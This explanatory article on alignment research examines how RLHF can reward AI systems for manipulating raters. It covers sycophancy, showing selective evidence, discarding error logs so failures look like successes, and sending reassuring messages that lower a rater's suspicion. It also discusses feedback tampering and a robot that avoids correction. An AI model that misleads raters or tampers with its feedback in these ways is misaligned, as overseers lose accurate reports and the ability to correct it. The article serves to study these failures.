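# Manipulation of human raters: how a capable AI system could earn approval for false claims by shaping what its raters believe

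## How human feedback trains an AI system, and where false beliefs enter

Developers train many AI systems partly on human ratings of their outputs, which makes the kinds of output that raters approve of more likely. Some raters are annotators paid to score outputs according to instructions, and others are ordinary users who press a thumbs-up button. This training relies on raters being able to tell good outputs from bad, and manipulation is one way it could fail. A system with enough influence over what its raters read, see and hear could lead them to believe something false, and training would then reward the system for saying it.

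No study has yet shown that whole process. The partial evidence ranges from mathematical results to records of deployed products and varies considerably in strength. How each piece applies depends on how a human judgement changes a model.

### From a judgement to a trained model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical score, and shifts towards actions that earn higher scores. The score is easy to define in chess, but nobody can write down a formula for "a helpful answer", so RLHF estimates one from people's choices.

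In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) built an early version of the loop for simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, spending three to five seconds on the average pair. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices, and the robot or game player then learned from those predictions. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, and the reward model's predictions replaced human judgements for the rest.

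*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes the standard procedure for language models, which has three stages. Developers first fine-tune a model on good example answers. They then have it write two answers to the same prompt, ask a rater which is better, and fit a reward model to many such choices. Finally, they adjust the language model to earn high scores from the reward model, minus a penalty that grows as its answers drift from those of the fine-tuned model. The penalty matters because the reward model is only a proxy for human judgement, and optimising a proxy too hard tends to produce behaviour nobody wanted.

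RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) also describes a newer kind of training that uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. AI models now do some of the judging that people used to do, though Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Human raters matter most where no automatic check exists, which includes many questions of fact.

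Researchers usually describe a rater's choice between outputs A and B with a simple rule:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(value of A − value of B))

P is the probability that the rater picks A. The values are numbers for how good each output is. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. A difference of zero gives 50%, and a large positive difference gives nearly 100%. The positive number β sets how sharply the rater responds to differences. With β near zero, the rater chooses almost at random, and with a large β, the rater nearly always picks the better output. Christiano and colleagues compare the rule to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Fitting a reward model means finding scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this rule.

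*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), a formal study of raters with limited information, replaces the actual value of each output with the value the rater expects it to have, given what the rater believes. False beliefs enter through that expectation.

Suppose a town's tap water exceeded the legal limit for lead last summer. A rater compares two answers about whether it did. A says yes and B says no. Let a correct answer be worth 2 to the rater and a wrong one 0, and let β be 1. A rater who knows the test results picks A 88% of the time. A rater who is 90% sure the water was within the limit expects a value of 0.2 from A and 1.8 from B, and picks B about 83% of the time.

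The training data then record that the rater preferred B to A, but not why. The reward model learns to give B the higher score, as it would if B were true, so the rater's false belief enters training as if it were a fact about the answers. Even a partial change in belief helps the false answer. Raising a rater's confidence that the water was fine from 30% to 60% raises that answer's chance of winning from 31% to 60%, with no change to the answer itself.

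Raters' careless mistakes do much less damage than a false belief that many raters share. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater responds at random, and random errors largely cancel out over enough comparisons. A shared false belief biases raters' comparisons in the same direction, so collecting more of them only makes the reward model more confident in the error.

### Four degrees of influence

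A system could profit from a false belief about the town's water with very different amounts of control over the rater.

The easiest way to earn approval for a false claim is to agree with a rater who already believes it. The rater mentions in the prompt that the water was fine, and the answer says the same. This is sycophancy, telling people what they already believe or want to hear. It creates no new belief, but it may preserve one that the rater would otherwise have dropped, which *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* counts as a form of deception. It also doesn't require a falsehood that raters share, since each conversation reveals what that user thinks. Lambert lists an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the answers. Separating the two jobs would remove some of the incentive to agree,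 but it makes long conversations hard to collect.

A persuasive answer can also win over a rater who had no opinion. It cites figures and describes the town's new filters in confident language. Language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) suggests that this may be because such wording fooled the people labelling their outputs. A rater who looks up the test results can still catch the error.

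That remedy weakens when the system controls the evidence about its own task. Suppose the rater asks the system to search the town's records, and it finds twelve lead tests but shows only the nine that came back clean. Those nine support the wrong answer, however carefully the rater reads them. Lang and colleagues note that ChatGPT users can press thumbs-up or thumbs-down without seeing the web pages that the model read. Their main example is an assistant that installs software and hides the error messages, so that a failed installation looks successful. They also imagine a system that manages someone's assets and reports gains that never happened.

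The most far-reaching influence on raters comes before they rate anything, through their information environment: the search results, documents, people and AI assistants they learn from. Before anyone asks about lead in the town's water, residents may have spent weeks reading in news summaries and chatbot answers that the water was fine. A diligent rater who checks answer B against several seemingly independent pages then finds that they all agree with it, which makes the rater more likely to approve the false claim. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, discusses persuasion in general and not training, but describes the kind of reach this would require: AI systems that produce enormous volumes of reviews, news articles and opinion essays, and personal assistants that people trust as blindly as they now trust navigation apps.

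### What has to happen for training to reward the influence

Training teaches a system to shape raters' beliefs before they judge its claims only if four conditions hold. The system's outputs must influence what raters believe, and the resulting belief must be false. Raters must then approve a claim because it fits that belief, and training must reinforce both the claim and the influence that made it believable.

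The last link looks hardest to complete. A persuasive answer contains both the claim and the persuasion, so one good score strengthens both. But if a news summary that a rater read in March leads them to approve an answer in May, the summary gets no credit unless something in the training connects the two. Myopic training, in which each output earns only its own immediate feedback, does not connect them directly. Carroll and colleagues argue that the incentive to manipulate grows with a system's power to influence people and with the length of time over which it optimises. They add that in recommender systems, the software that picks what people see on social media, repeated retraining and tuning might favour long-run manipulation even when each model optimises only short-term measures.

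If training doesn't strengthen the model's influence on what raters believe, the damage is smaller. Raters still approve the false claim, and the model still learns to make it, but it doesn't learn to shape their beliefs beforehand. When training does strengthen that influence, the result is feedback tampering, which means acting on the people or the process behind the training signal instead of doing the task better.

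A system can also earn undeserved reward without any rater being wrong. A reward model predicts human judgments imperfectly, so it may give a high score to an odd phrase or movement that every person would reject. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting fresh comparisons during training prevented their systems from exploiting such weaknesses, because people marked down the new behaviour and the reward model learned from their ratings. This doesn't work when the raters themselves hold a false belief, because they make the same mistake in the fresh comparisons. If a reward model predicts human choices almost perfectly, its developer can rule out a flawed predictor but still doesn't know whether the humans were right.

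### Annotators and users

How exposed raters are to manipulation depends on who they are. Annotators work from detailed instructions, which can tell them to check sources or to ignore a confident tone. They sometimes work on prompts that someone else wrote, and Lambert describes contracts under which their judgements arrive in weekly batches. They usually read a system's answer as part of a job and have no stake in its conclusion. But they use the same search engines and read the same news as everyone else, so a false belief that is common in those sources will be common among them too.

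Users choose the topic, often when they already have opinions about it, and may have spent months getting their information from the system they are rating. They also choose when to rate. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained language models at Meta partly on "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to the Meta AI chatbot's messages. About 0.1% of messages received one, and these were concentrated in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. In a live test, the version that gave these reactions the most weight received 28% more of them than a version trained without them. Its tone became more positive and bubbly, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell.

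Training on hearts also led the model to keep ending replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Han and colleagues classify this as reward hacking, the exploitation of a gap between the score and what the developers wanted. Users often react with a heart when a conversation closes warmly, so these endings can earn approval without creating a false belief. Other features of the set-up are more relevant to belief. The reward model's input included up to ten turns of conversation before each rated message, so an answer early in a chat could set up approval for a later one. A heart also carries almost no information about accuracy. Han and colleagues warn that the signal mainly captures positive tone and needs separate checks, including for factuality.

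Users have one advantage over annotators, who seldom find out whether an answer was right. Users sometimes do, when they run the code or try the recipe, though usually after they have rated the answer.

### Whether deception requires intent

Describing all this as a system tricking people implies intent, since in ordinary usage one can mislead by accident but deceives on purpose. In 2023, Ward and colleagues adopted a definition of this kind, under which to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver does not hold. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) illustrates how to test for intention from behaviour alone. In a simple game, a player who is sometimes weak always defends, so that an opponent will assume strength and not attack. The test fixes the opponent's behaviour so that it never attacks. If the player then retreats honestly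 when weak, it had been bluffing to prevent an attack. Applied to the lead question, the test would guarantee approval whatever the rater believed and check whether the system went back to the true answer.

Other definitions of deception do not require intent. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define it as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than truth, and say that the system need not literally have beliefs or goals. They count sycophancy as an example. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) proposes three signs that distinguish a learned pattern from a chance error: the misleading output becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the system, it recurs in similar contexts, and it measurably changes what the receiver believes and does. Instead of intent, *Domain-independent deception* considers whether people would be much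 less likely to comply if they knew about the manipulation or its goal.

Tarsney defines deception only by its effect on the listener. A statement is deceptive if it tends to move people away from the beliefs they would endorse after seeing all the relevant available information and having enough time to think. This definition works well for a slanted answer, but less well when the system has shaped the information environment. "Available" information means what is in the public record, and if that record is full of false reports about the water, even a patient reader might endorse the false answer. Park and colleagues' definition is more useful in that case, though it requires someone else to establish what is false.

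Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, since true statements can manipulate too. For example, someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about real crashes. They describe manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They argue that a definition without intent covers too much, because a system trying actions at random might mislead someone once by accident. But including intent makes manipulation hard to measure, since researchers don't agree on what intent in an AI system is or how to detect it. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert, while Tarsney notes that advertising can manipulate people who know what it is for.

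Han and colleagues had their model generate four candidate answers to a prompt, then updated it using the one selected by score. If the misleading candidate scores best, the update makes similar answers more likely, and after many rounds the model misleads reliably. The model never needs a plan or any representation of the rater, because the answer's effect on the score is enough. The term "deception" therefore fits this process less well than "belief shaping", which means changing what a rater believes, before or during rating, in a way that improves the feedback the system receives.

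Whether a model intends to mislead raters still affects how it responds when they get better evidence. If it has only picked up a misleading habit, it should lose that habit once raters mark it down, but a model that works out how to win approval may look for another way to mislead them.

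## What theory shows when raters see only part of what happened

Raters often see a system's results without seeing everything it did to get them, so they have to guess the rest. Researchers call this partial observation. Lang and colleagues show mathematically that ordinary RLHF, learning from ratings based on such guesses, favours whatever looks best to the rater. When that differs from what is actually best, the resulting system misleads the rater about its results, sacrifices real value to make a good impression, or does both.

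### What RLHF learns from a partial view

Lang and colleagues describe a task as a sequence of states of the world, called a history here. Each history has a true value, G, the sum of how much the rater would like each state if they saw it in full. The system sees the whole history, but the rater sees only observations of it, such as a log file.

The rater uses those observations to form a belief, B, which gives a probability to each history that might lie behind them. For example, the assistant that found twelve lead tests in the town's records showed the rater only the nine clean ones. The rater might think it 80% likely that there were only nine tests, and 20% likely that the assistant left some out. If a complete answer is worth 2 to the rater and a selective one 0, the rater expects this answer to be worth 1.6, when it is actually worth 0.

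Lang and colleagues write G_obs for the value of a history as it looks to the rater. When each history always produces the same observations, the formula is:

G_obs(history) = sum, over every possible history h, of B(h, given what the rater saw) × G(h)

RLHF recovers this quantity from the rater's choices. Under the choice rule described earlier, the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks one output over another equals β times the difference between the values the rater expects them to have. With enough comparisons, a reward model can estimate the odds and recover that difference. But standard RLHF assumes the rater saw everything, so it treats a difference in the rater's expectations as a difference in the value of what happened. Two histories that look the same to the rater therefore get the same score, even if they differ greatly.

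A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. Let J be a policy's average true value, and J_obs the average value it appears to have. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF gives the top rank to the policy with the highest J_obs.

Some developers skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on raters' comparisons, a method known as direct preference optimisation. This doesn't avoid the problem, because the error is already in the comparisons. Earlier work had proved that a family of methods including this one converges on a policy that maximises an implicit reward function, fitted as closely as possible to the raters' choices. Lang and colleagues point out that if raters based those choices on partial observations, the implicit function is again G_obs.

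### The hidden error message

In the paper's main example, a rater sees only the log of an assistant's work on a computer. The assistant has installed the graphics drivers and may now try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics chips. It can skip the installation, try it with normal logging, or try it with a command that discards any error messages.

A successful installation is worth 11 in total and appears in the log whichever command the assistant used. Stopping after the drivers is worth 1, and a visible failure is worth −4. A hidden failure is worth −4 − r, where r is how much the rater dislikes having errors concealed.

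A hidden failure and an early stop leave the same log, which mentions only the drivers. The rater's suspicion, p_H, is the probability they give to a hidden failure when they see that log. Suppose r is 1, the installation succeeds half the time, and p_H is 0.2.

With normal logging, the assistant earns 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 on average. If it discards errors, it earns 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.0, so normal logging is better. But the rater doesn't see the hidden failures. When they read the short log, they think there is a 20% chance of an outcome worth −5 and an 80% chance of one worth 1, which averages −0.2. To the rater, discarding errors therefore appears to earn 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 5.4 on average.

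| Policy | True average value | Value as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Install with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install and discard errors | 3.0 | 5.4 |

In this example, RLHF selects the policy that discards errors, even though the rater knows about this trick, dislikes it, and suspects it one time in five.

How suspicious would the rater have to be? The short log looks like p_H × (−4 − r) + (1 − p_H) × 1, which simplifies to 1 − p_H(5 + r). A visible failure looks like −4. Successes look the same under both commands, so the choice between the commands depends only on failures, and hiding them wins whenever

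1 − p_H(5 + r) > −4, which means p_H < 5/(5 + r).

When r is 1, RLHF prefers honest logging only if the rater thinks a hidden failure is more than 83% likely. Stronger disapproval of concealment, meaning a higher r, lowers this threshold but doesn't remove it. When r is 45, a rater who thinks a hidden failure is less than 10% likely still rewards concealment. The formula doesn't include the chance of success, as long as failure is possible.

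Lang and colleagues checked the threshold by training on a simulated rater with different values of r and p_H. The learned behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicts.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure two kinds of error. Overestimation error is how much better a history looks to the rater than it is, and underestimation error is how much worse it looks. Each is zero when the rater errs in the other direction. A policy's overestimation and underestimation errors are the averages over the histories it produces. In the example, the policy that discards errors has an average overestimation error of 2.4, the gap between 5.4 and 3.0. Normal logging has none, because the rater values its results correctly.

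A policy shows deceptive inflation if it makes the rater overestimate its performance more than the best policy would and also looks better to the rater than the best policy. These two conditions express Park and colleagues' definition of deception mathematically and, like that definition, don't require intent.

The comparison with the best policy matters because it gives a baseline from a system that actually does the task. In Filan's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, a podcast interview, the co-author Emmons describes testing candidate definitions on a system that does nothing. A system that read page 79 of the phone book aloud would better inform someone who wants to know which name is on that page, but it would be odd to call the idle system deceptive for that reason. Measuring errors in value excludes facts the rater doesn't care about. Some overestimation can also be harmless, since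 even the best policy looks better than it is in one of the paper's examples.

A system can also raise its apparent value by correcting a rater who underestimates it. That is usually welcome. Lang and colleagues call it overjustification when a policy reduces underestimation compared with the best policy but is worth less than that policy. They compare it to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting going through last week's work, leaving the adviser better informed but with no time to discuss what to do next.

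The CUDA example produces overjustification when the installation will probably fail. Suppose it succeeds only 10% of the time, r is still 1, and the rater is 90% sure that a short log conceals a failure. Stopping is the best policy and is worth 1, but the rater values it at −4.4. Trying the installation with normal logging is worth −2.5, and the rater values it correctly. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to try the installation, because the rater prefers a visible failure to a short log that may conceal one.

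Filan suggested in the interview that overjustification is partly a downside of reasonable caution, and that someone worried about a system's conduct might welcome the extra information. Emmons largely agreed, and wouldn't call it a new danger. It reflects a pressure in RLHF against deception, since a system can gain approval by showing raters good work they would otherwise miss.

### Why at least one of them must occur

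In their Theorem 4.5, Lang and colleagues prove that when RLHF's preferred policy is not truly the best, and the best policy is not one that RLHF prefers, RLHF's policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof rests on an identity that holds for every policy:

average overestimation − average underestimation = J_obs − J

This is true because any gap between how a history looks and what it is worth must be either overestimation or underestimation. RLHF's policy looks better than the best policy but is worth less, so its J_obs is higher and its J is lower. The difference J_obs − J, which equals overestimation minus underestimation, is therefore larger for RLHF's policy. That requires more overestimation or less underestimation than under the best policy. More overestimation meets the definition of deceptive inflation, and less underestimation meets the definition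 of overjustification.

The theorem assumes that the state of the world fully determines what the rater sees, that the rater chooses according to the expected-value rule, that comparisons are unlimited, and that training finds the policy with the highest J_obs. Real raters don't compute expected values so neatly. Lang and colleagues consider it optimistic to assume they do, and expect practical problems to be at least as bad.

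Even granting all of this, the result is conditional. It doesn't imply that RLHF always selects a bad policy, and it gives no estimate of how often that happens or how much value is lost. It does show that a rater can be misled without any special flaw in the training method. The algebra doesn't depend on RLHF and applies to any two policies where one is better and the other looks better, however someone chooses between them.

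Experimenters can also measure these errors by counting answers when each answer is either right or wrong, worth 1 or 0, and the rater either accepts or rejects it. The average overestimation error is then the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted. Dividing that by the share of answers that are wrong gives the false-approval rate, the proportion of wrong answers that raters accept. If training raises approval without producing more right answers, raters must be accepting more wrong answers or rejecting fewer right ones.

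### How much suspicion helps

In the CUDA example, telling raters to be more suspicious fixes the problem if the installation has more than a one-in-three chance of success. Trying the installation is then the best policy, and a rater whose suspicion exceeds the threshold will get honest logging.

If the next step has less than a one in three chance of succeeding, the assistant should stop after installing the drivers, but RLHF never teaches it to, however suspicious the rater is. An attempt that discards errors either succeeds visibly or leaves the same log as stopping, so on average it looks better than stopping. The assistant learns to hide failures from a trusting rater and to make the futile attempts described above for a suspicious one.

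Lang and colleagues prove that the problem disappears, with J_obs equal to J, if the rater knows exactly what policy they are rating, understands the environment, and reasons perfectly. A rater who knew that the assistant always tries the installation and always discards errors would read every short log as a failure. Lang and colleagues call these conditions unrealistic. A policy also changes during training, so a belief about it that was accurate last week may be wrong now.

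Filan noted that a rater's belief may help create a system that doesn't fit it. A rater who thinks there is an 80% chance of deception may get a system that overjustifies, while one who thinks there is a 1% chance may get a system that deceives. Emmons said that he and his co-authors had considered treating the rater's belief as a strategic choice, made for the behaviour it leads to. In the CUDA example with even odds of success, the rater would have to remain more than 83% sure of a trick that the trained assistant never uses.

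In some cases, no rule for choosing between what raters see will lead ordinary RLHF to the best action. Lang and colleagues give an example with three outcomes, two of which look identical to the rater. Aiming for the better of those two is the best action, but it occasionally produces the third outcome instead. If the rater's choices favour the appearance the two share, the system aims for the worse of them, because that produces the appearance every time. If the rater's choices favour the third outcome, the system aims for that.

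### Correcting for the rater's belief

The problem comes partly from assuming that raters see everything. If the developer knew what raters saw and what they concluded from it, the developer could interpret their choices correctly in training. The simplest example Emmons gives in the interview is a rater whose screen swaps red and blue. The rater's choices seem to favour blue, but anyone who knows about the screen can infer that the rater prefers red.

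Lang and colleagues ask how much a system could learn this way with unlimited comparisons and an exact description of the rater's belief. They write the belief as a table B, with a row for each set of observations and a column for each history. Each entry is the probability the rater gives to that history after seeing those observations. Multiplying B by G, the list of the histories' true values, gives the value the rater expects from each set of observations. The system can learn these expected values from the comparisons, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. It must then work back from them to G.

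Sometimes a system can't work out the true values from the rater's feedback, because different values would produce identical feedback. For example, the log of a successful CUDA installation looks the same whether or not the assistant discarded errors. Suppose both kinds of success have a true value of 11, and the rater thinks they are equally likely. If an ordinary success were worth −89 and a success with errors discarded were worth 111, the average would still be 11, and the rater would make the same choices. A system that settled on those values would learn to discard errors, even with a perfect model of what the rater believes.

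Theorem 5.2 describes exactly what remains uncertain. The system can add any change to G that vanishes when multiplied by B, so that it affects no comparison, and that is a sum of values attached to individual states, as G is. These changes form the set ker B ∩ im Γ, which Lang and colleagues call the ambiguity. Here Γ is the operation that adds up state values along a history. If the ambiguity contains only zero, the feedback determines G up to a constant.

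The second condition can help a system that the first would not, as the paper's other installation example illustrates. An assistant has installed the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, a package for numerical work. Normal logging reports only errors, so a successful NumPy installation leaves the same log as stopping after Python. The assistant can also choose verbose logging, which proves that the installation succeeded but adds text that the rater would prefer not to see.

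A quiet success is worth 5 more than stopping, and a failure is worth 1 less. Suppose the rater is 90% confident that a quiet log means success. The rater then values that log at 4.5 more than a known stop. The system can work out what a known stop is worth by comparing other histories whose logs leave no doubt, because the same states occur in them. It then divides 4.5 by 0.9 to recover the true difference of 5.

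In the interview, Emmons explains the difference by treating each judgement as a mix of the rater's views of several possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. A system can separate those views if the weights vary enough between judgements. If the weights of two outcomes are always in the same ratio, no amount of feedback will separate the rater's views of them.

Nobody knows a rater's beliefs exactly, so small errors in B matter too. Theorem 5.4 shows that when the ambiguity contains only zero and the assumed B is close enough to the true one, the error in the inferred values is at most proportional to the error in B. But the multiplier depends on B and can be large. In the NumPy example, where the rater's confidence is 90%, a developer who assumed 85% would infer a value of about 5.3 for a quiet success, close to the true 5. If the rater's confidence were 10%,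 the quiet log would look only 0.5 better than a known stop. A developer who assumed 15% would then infer 3.3, and one who assumed 5% would infer 10.

### A small test of the correction

Lang and colleagues tried the correction on both installation examples, using a simulated rater whose beliefs they specified and setting r to 1. They gave the reward learner the exact probability of each choice for all 28 pairs of distinct histories. They then computed the best policy for the learned rewards, once with ordinary RLHF and once with the rater's belief built into the calculation.

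| Task | Chance of success | Rater's belief on seeing the ambiguous log | Ordinary RLHF | With the belief modelled | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% sure of a hidden failure | Discards errors | Discards errors | Normal logging |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% sure of a hidden failure | Tries with normal logging | Stops | Stops |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% sure of a quiet success | Stops | Normal logging | Normal logging |
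| NumPy | 50% | 10% sure of a quiet success | Verbose logging | Normal logging | Normal logging |

Ordinary RLHF failed in all four cases, and modelling the rater's belief produced the best policy in three of them. In the third case, the system can inflate its results by doing nothing, because the rater trusts quiet logs so much that a system that stops gets credit for an installation that never took place.

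The score of three out of four slightly overstates how well the correction worked. Ambiguity remains in both CUDA cases, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success in one of them to luck. Only the two NumPy cases show the correction working for the reason the theory gives. All four cases involve a handful of states and a simulated rater whose beliefs the learner knew exactly, so they show that the method can work in principle but provide little evidence about whether it would work on people.

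The correction can even make matters worse. Suppose that two options look identical to the rater and are equally good, while a third looks different and is better. Ordinary RLHF chooses the third. A system that models the rater's belief might assign a very high value to one of the identical options and a very low value to the other, because the feedback reveals only their average. It would then choose the option it had overvalued. Lang and colleagues leave open how a system should choose among values that fit the feedback equally well, or how it could act cautiously when it can't choose.

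Their other suggestions are meant to give raters more information. A developer could combine many easy judgements based on partial observations with a few laborious ones based on everything that happened. Raters could also question the system about what it did, but this would require a way to find out what information the system actually has, an unsolved problem called eliciting latent knowledge.

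### From whole histories to features

Outside toy examples, nobody could write down a rater's probabilities for every possible history, and raters don't think that way. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces histories with features, the broader properties that a rater cares about. A feature might be that a robot grasped the ball or that a proof is correct. Each history has each feature to some degree, and the history's value is the sum of those degrees, weighted by how much the rater likes each feature. The rater's belief is then a list of how strongly the rater thinks each feature is present.

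One of their examples comes from an early experiment with a simulated robot hand. Raters watching on video sometimes thought the hand had grasped a ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong movement. If the developer knew that the raters believed they had seen a grasp, training could treat their approval as approval of grasping rather than of the movement that fooled them.

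This version also covers raters who see everything and still misjudge it. A mathematician may have every line of a proof and be unable to tell whether it is correct. Similarly, a rater who approves the statement that the town's water was fine may believe they are rewarding a correct answer. A system that took this into account could learn that the rater values correctness, without learning to repeat the false statement. It would still need another way to determine which answer is correct.

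Lang and Forré find an ambiguity like the one in the earlier paper. It disappears if the rater's beliefs about the observations vary enough to span every combination of features that can occur. A rater who always assumes confident answers are correct wouldn't meet this condition, because their feedback would never distinguish confidence from correctness.

The basic theory assumes that the developer knows everything about how the rater gives feedback except how much the rater values each feature. Lang and Forré acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since nobody can fully list the features a person uses. They therefore show that a broader model can replace the exact one. The broader model must be able to represent every set of values and every pattern of feedback that the rater's true belief model allows, and it must have no ambiguity of its own. This is possible when some linear translation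 from the model's features to the rater's agrees with the rater's beliefs about what they observe.

They propose building such a model from the internal representations of a large pretrained AI model. They hope this will work because interpretability researchers have already found linear translations from the internals of language models to features that people can understand. The proposal is preliminary, and the work is entirely theoretical. In practice, a developer would still have to establish that the broader model covers what a particular rater believes.

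### When the system describes its own work

The CUDA example treats p_H as fixed, though a system that could talk to the rater might lower it. More generally, Lang and colleagues assume a single rater who has stable preferences and always draws the same conclusions from the same evidence. They also assume that the system can change what the rater sees only by changing the state of the world, for instance by sending error messages where the rater will never see them. This excludes a system that gives raters its own account of what happened, like the imagined asset manager that reports gains its client never made. Lang and colleagues mention this as an additional problem but don't analyze it.

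## What theory shows when the system can change the rater

If an assistant can talk its rater out of being suspicious, the rater's beliefs are part of the environment the assistant can change, like the files on a computer.

### Reassurance before the installation

The following extension of the installation example is an illustration with invented numbers and doesn't come from Lang and colleagues. As before, the installation succeeds half the time, and r, the rater's extra dislike of a concealed failure, is 1. This time the rater starts out 90% sure that a short log conceals a failure. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 3.3, while honest logging is worth 3.5, so RLHF selects honest logging.

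Now suppose the assistant can first send reassuring messages, such as a promise that it always reports errors. Each message halves the odds the rater gives to a hidden failure, which start at 9 to 1. Each also costs 0.1, because the rater finds it mildly annoying. The score for hiding errors is then

6 − 3 × suspicion − 0.1 × number of messages.

| Messages sent first | Rater's suspicion | Score for hiding errors |
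|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 3.30 |
| 1 | 82% | 3.45 |
| 2 | 69% | 3.72 |
| 3 | 53% | 4.11 |
| 7 | 7% | 5.10 |

A single message isn't worth sending. It lowers suspicion to just below 83%, the threshold under which hiding errors outscores honest logging, but the gain of about 0.05 is smaller than the 0.1 penalty for sending it. With two messages, hiding errors scores higher than the 3.5 for honest logging, and seven messages give the highest score. Meanwhile, the installation's true value falls from 3.5 to 3.0, before subtracting the annoyance the messages cause.

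The system can earn a reward without convincing the rater. After three messages, the rater still thinks a hidden failure is slightly more likely than not, but rewards the system anyway. This result depends heavily on how persuasive the messages are. If each one cut the rater's odds of a hidden failure by a tenth instead of a half, no number of messages would be worth sending.

### Routes to a higher score

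*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyses this kind of problem with causal influence diagrams. Arrows from causes to effects connect the system's decisions, the rewards it maximises, and other features of the situation. The system can gain by influencing something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive, but it can't prove that one exists, because the influence might not raise the reward.

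In the installation example, the assistant's command is meant to affect the rating through the state of the computer. The reassuring messages add another path, affecting the rating through the rater's suspicion without changing the computer's state.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish between tampering with the reward function and tampering with its inputs. Feedback tampering is the first kind, because it influences the feedback that trains the reward function. A self-driving car that exploits a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived is tampering with inputs. Giving a rater a false belief is closer to the GPS case, since the rater's standards haven't changed and only their information is wrong. In RLHF, though, tampering with the rater's information leads to tampering with the reward function, because the misinformed rater's choices train the reward model.

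One of their remedies is to make the system judge its plans by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing from switching to one that gives higher rewards. They illustrate this with a robot that should carry diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area. Its reward function wrongly favours rocks until the robot visits the user, who corrects the function. The robot can also change the function itself by standing on certain tiles. If it maximises whatever reward it receives, it uses the tiles to make the function reward both objects, then collects both.

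A robot that judges plans by its current reward function gains nothing from using the tiles, but it may have a reason to resist correction. If it foresees how a visit to the user would change its later behaviour, it stays away and keeps collecting rocks. If it plans as though its reward function will never change, it neither avoids the user nor uses the tiles, and ends up collecting diamonds.

That guarantee requires the reward function to affect the world only through the robot's own actions. A person's beliefs also affect the world through what that person does. For example, a resident who thinks the town's water is safe drinks it and tells the neighbours.

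Developers do something similar when they freeze a reward model while a language model trains against it. Nothing the language model writes can then change the scoring rule, but the effects of any earlier tampering remain. If the raters who supplied the comparisons found reassurance convincing, the frozen model will already give reassuring conversations high scores.

Everitt and colleagues suggest guarding against corrupted inputs by rewarding a system according to its own beliefs about the world. An assistant that believes the installation failed would then get no reward for a clean log. But the developer would have to read those beliefs correctly, which is close to the unsolved problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

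*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated world for testing whether a learner tampers with its feedback. Most simulations deliver rewards through a channel the learner can't alter. REALab instead stores the reward as the distance between two blocks, which the learner can push or carry. Moving a block changes the feedback, much as misleading a rater would.

The intended task was to collect apples. A learner that maximised the reward it observed ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them away. A second learner received advice on the value of each action and always chose the action with the highest advised value, without considering later advice. It mostly collected apples, but when an apple lay beside a block, it picked up the block. A third learner, which imitated a demonstrator, left the blocks alone.

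The advised learner is the most informative case for human feedback. Because it considered only one step at a time, it did not make a special trip to the blocks, but it still tampered when doing so brought an immediate benefit. Similarly, a short horizon could discourage an assistant from spending several messages on reassurance but still reward a persuasive false answer. Decoupled approval, which collects feedback on actions other than the one the system takes, is meant to remove that immediate benefit.

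REALab makes tampering easy to measure because the experimenter can compare the value written to the blocks with the value the learner reads. To measure influence on human raters in the same way, the experimenter would need to know what the raters would have said without it. Human raters, unlike blocks, can also become suspicious when something tries to influence them.

### When the rater changes along the way

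Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, provide a more general model of a changeable rater. An ordinary model of reinforcement learning describes the state of the world, s, and scores what happens with a fixed reward function. They add θ, the person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action a can change both:

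T(next s, next θ | s, θ, a)

T gives the probability of each combined result. The reward function, R_θ, also depends on θ, so the same person can score the same event differently at different times. In the installation example, θ is the rater's suspicion.

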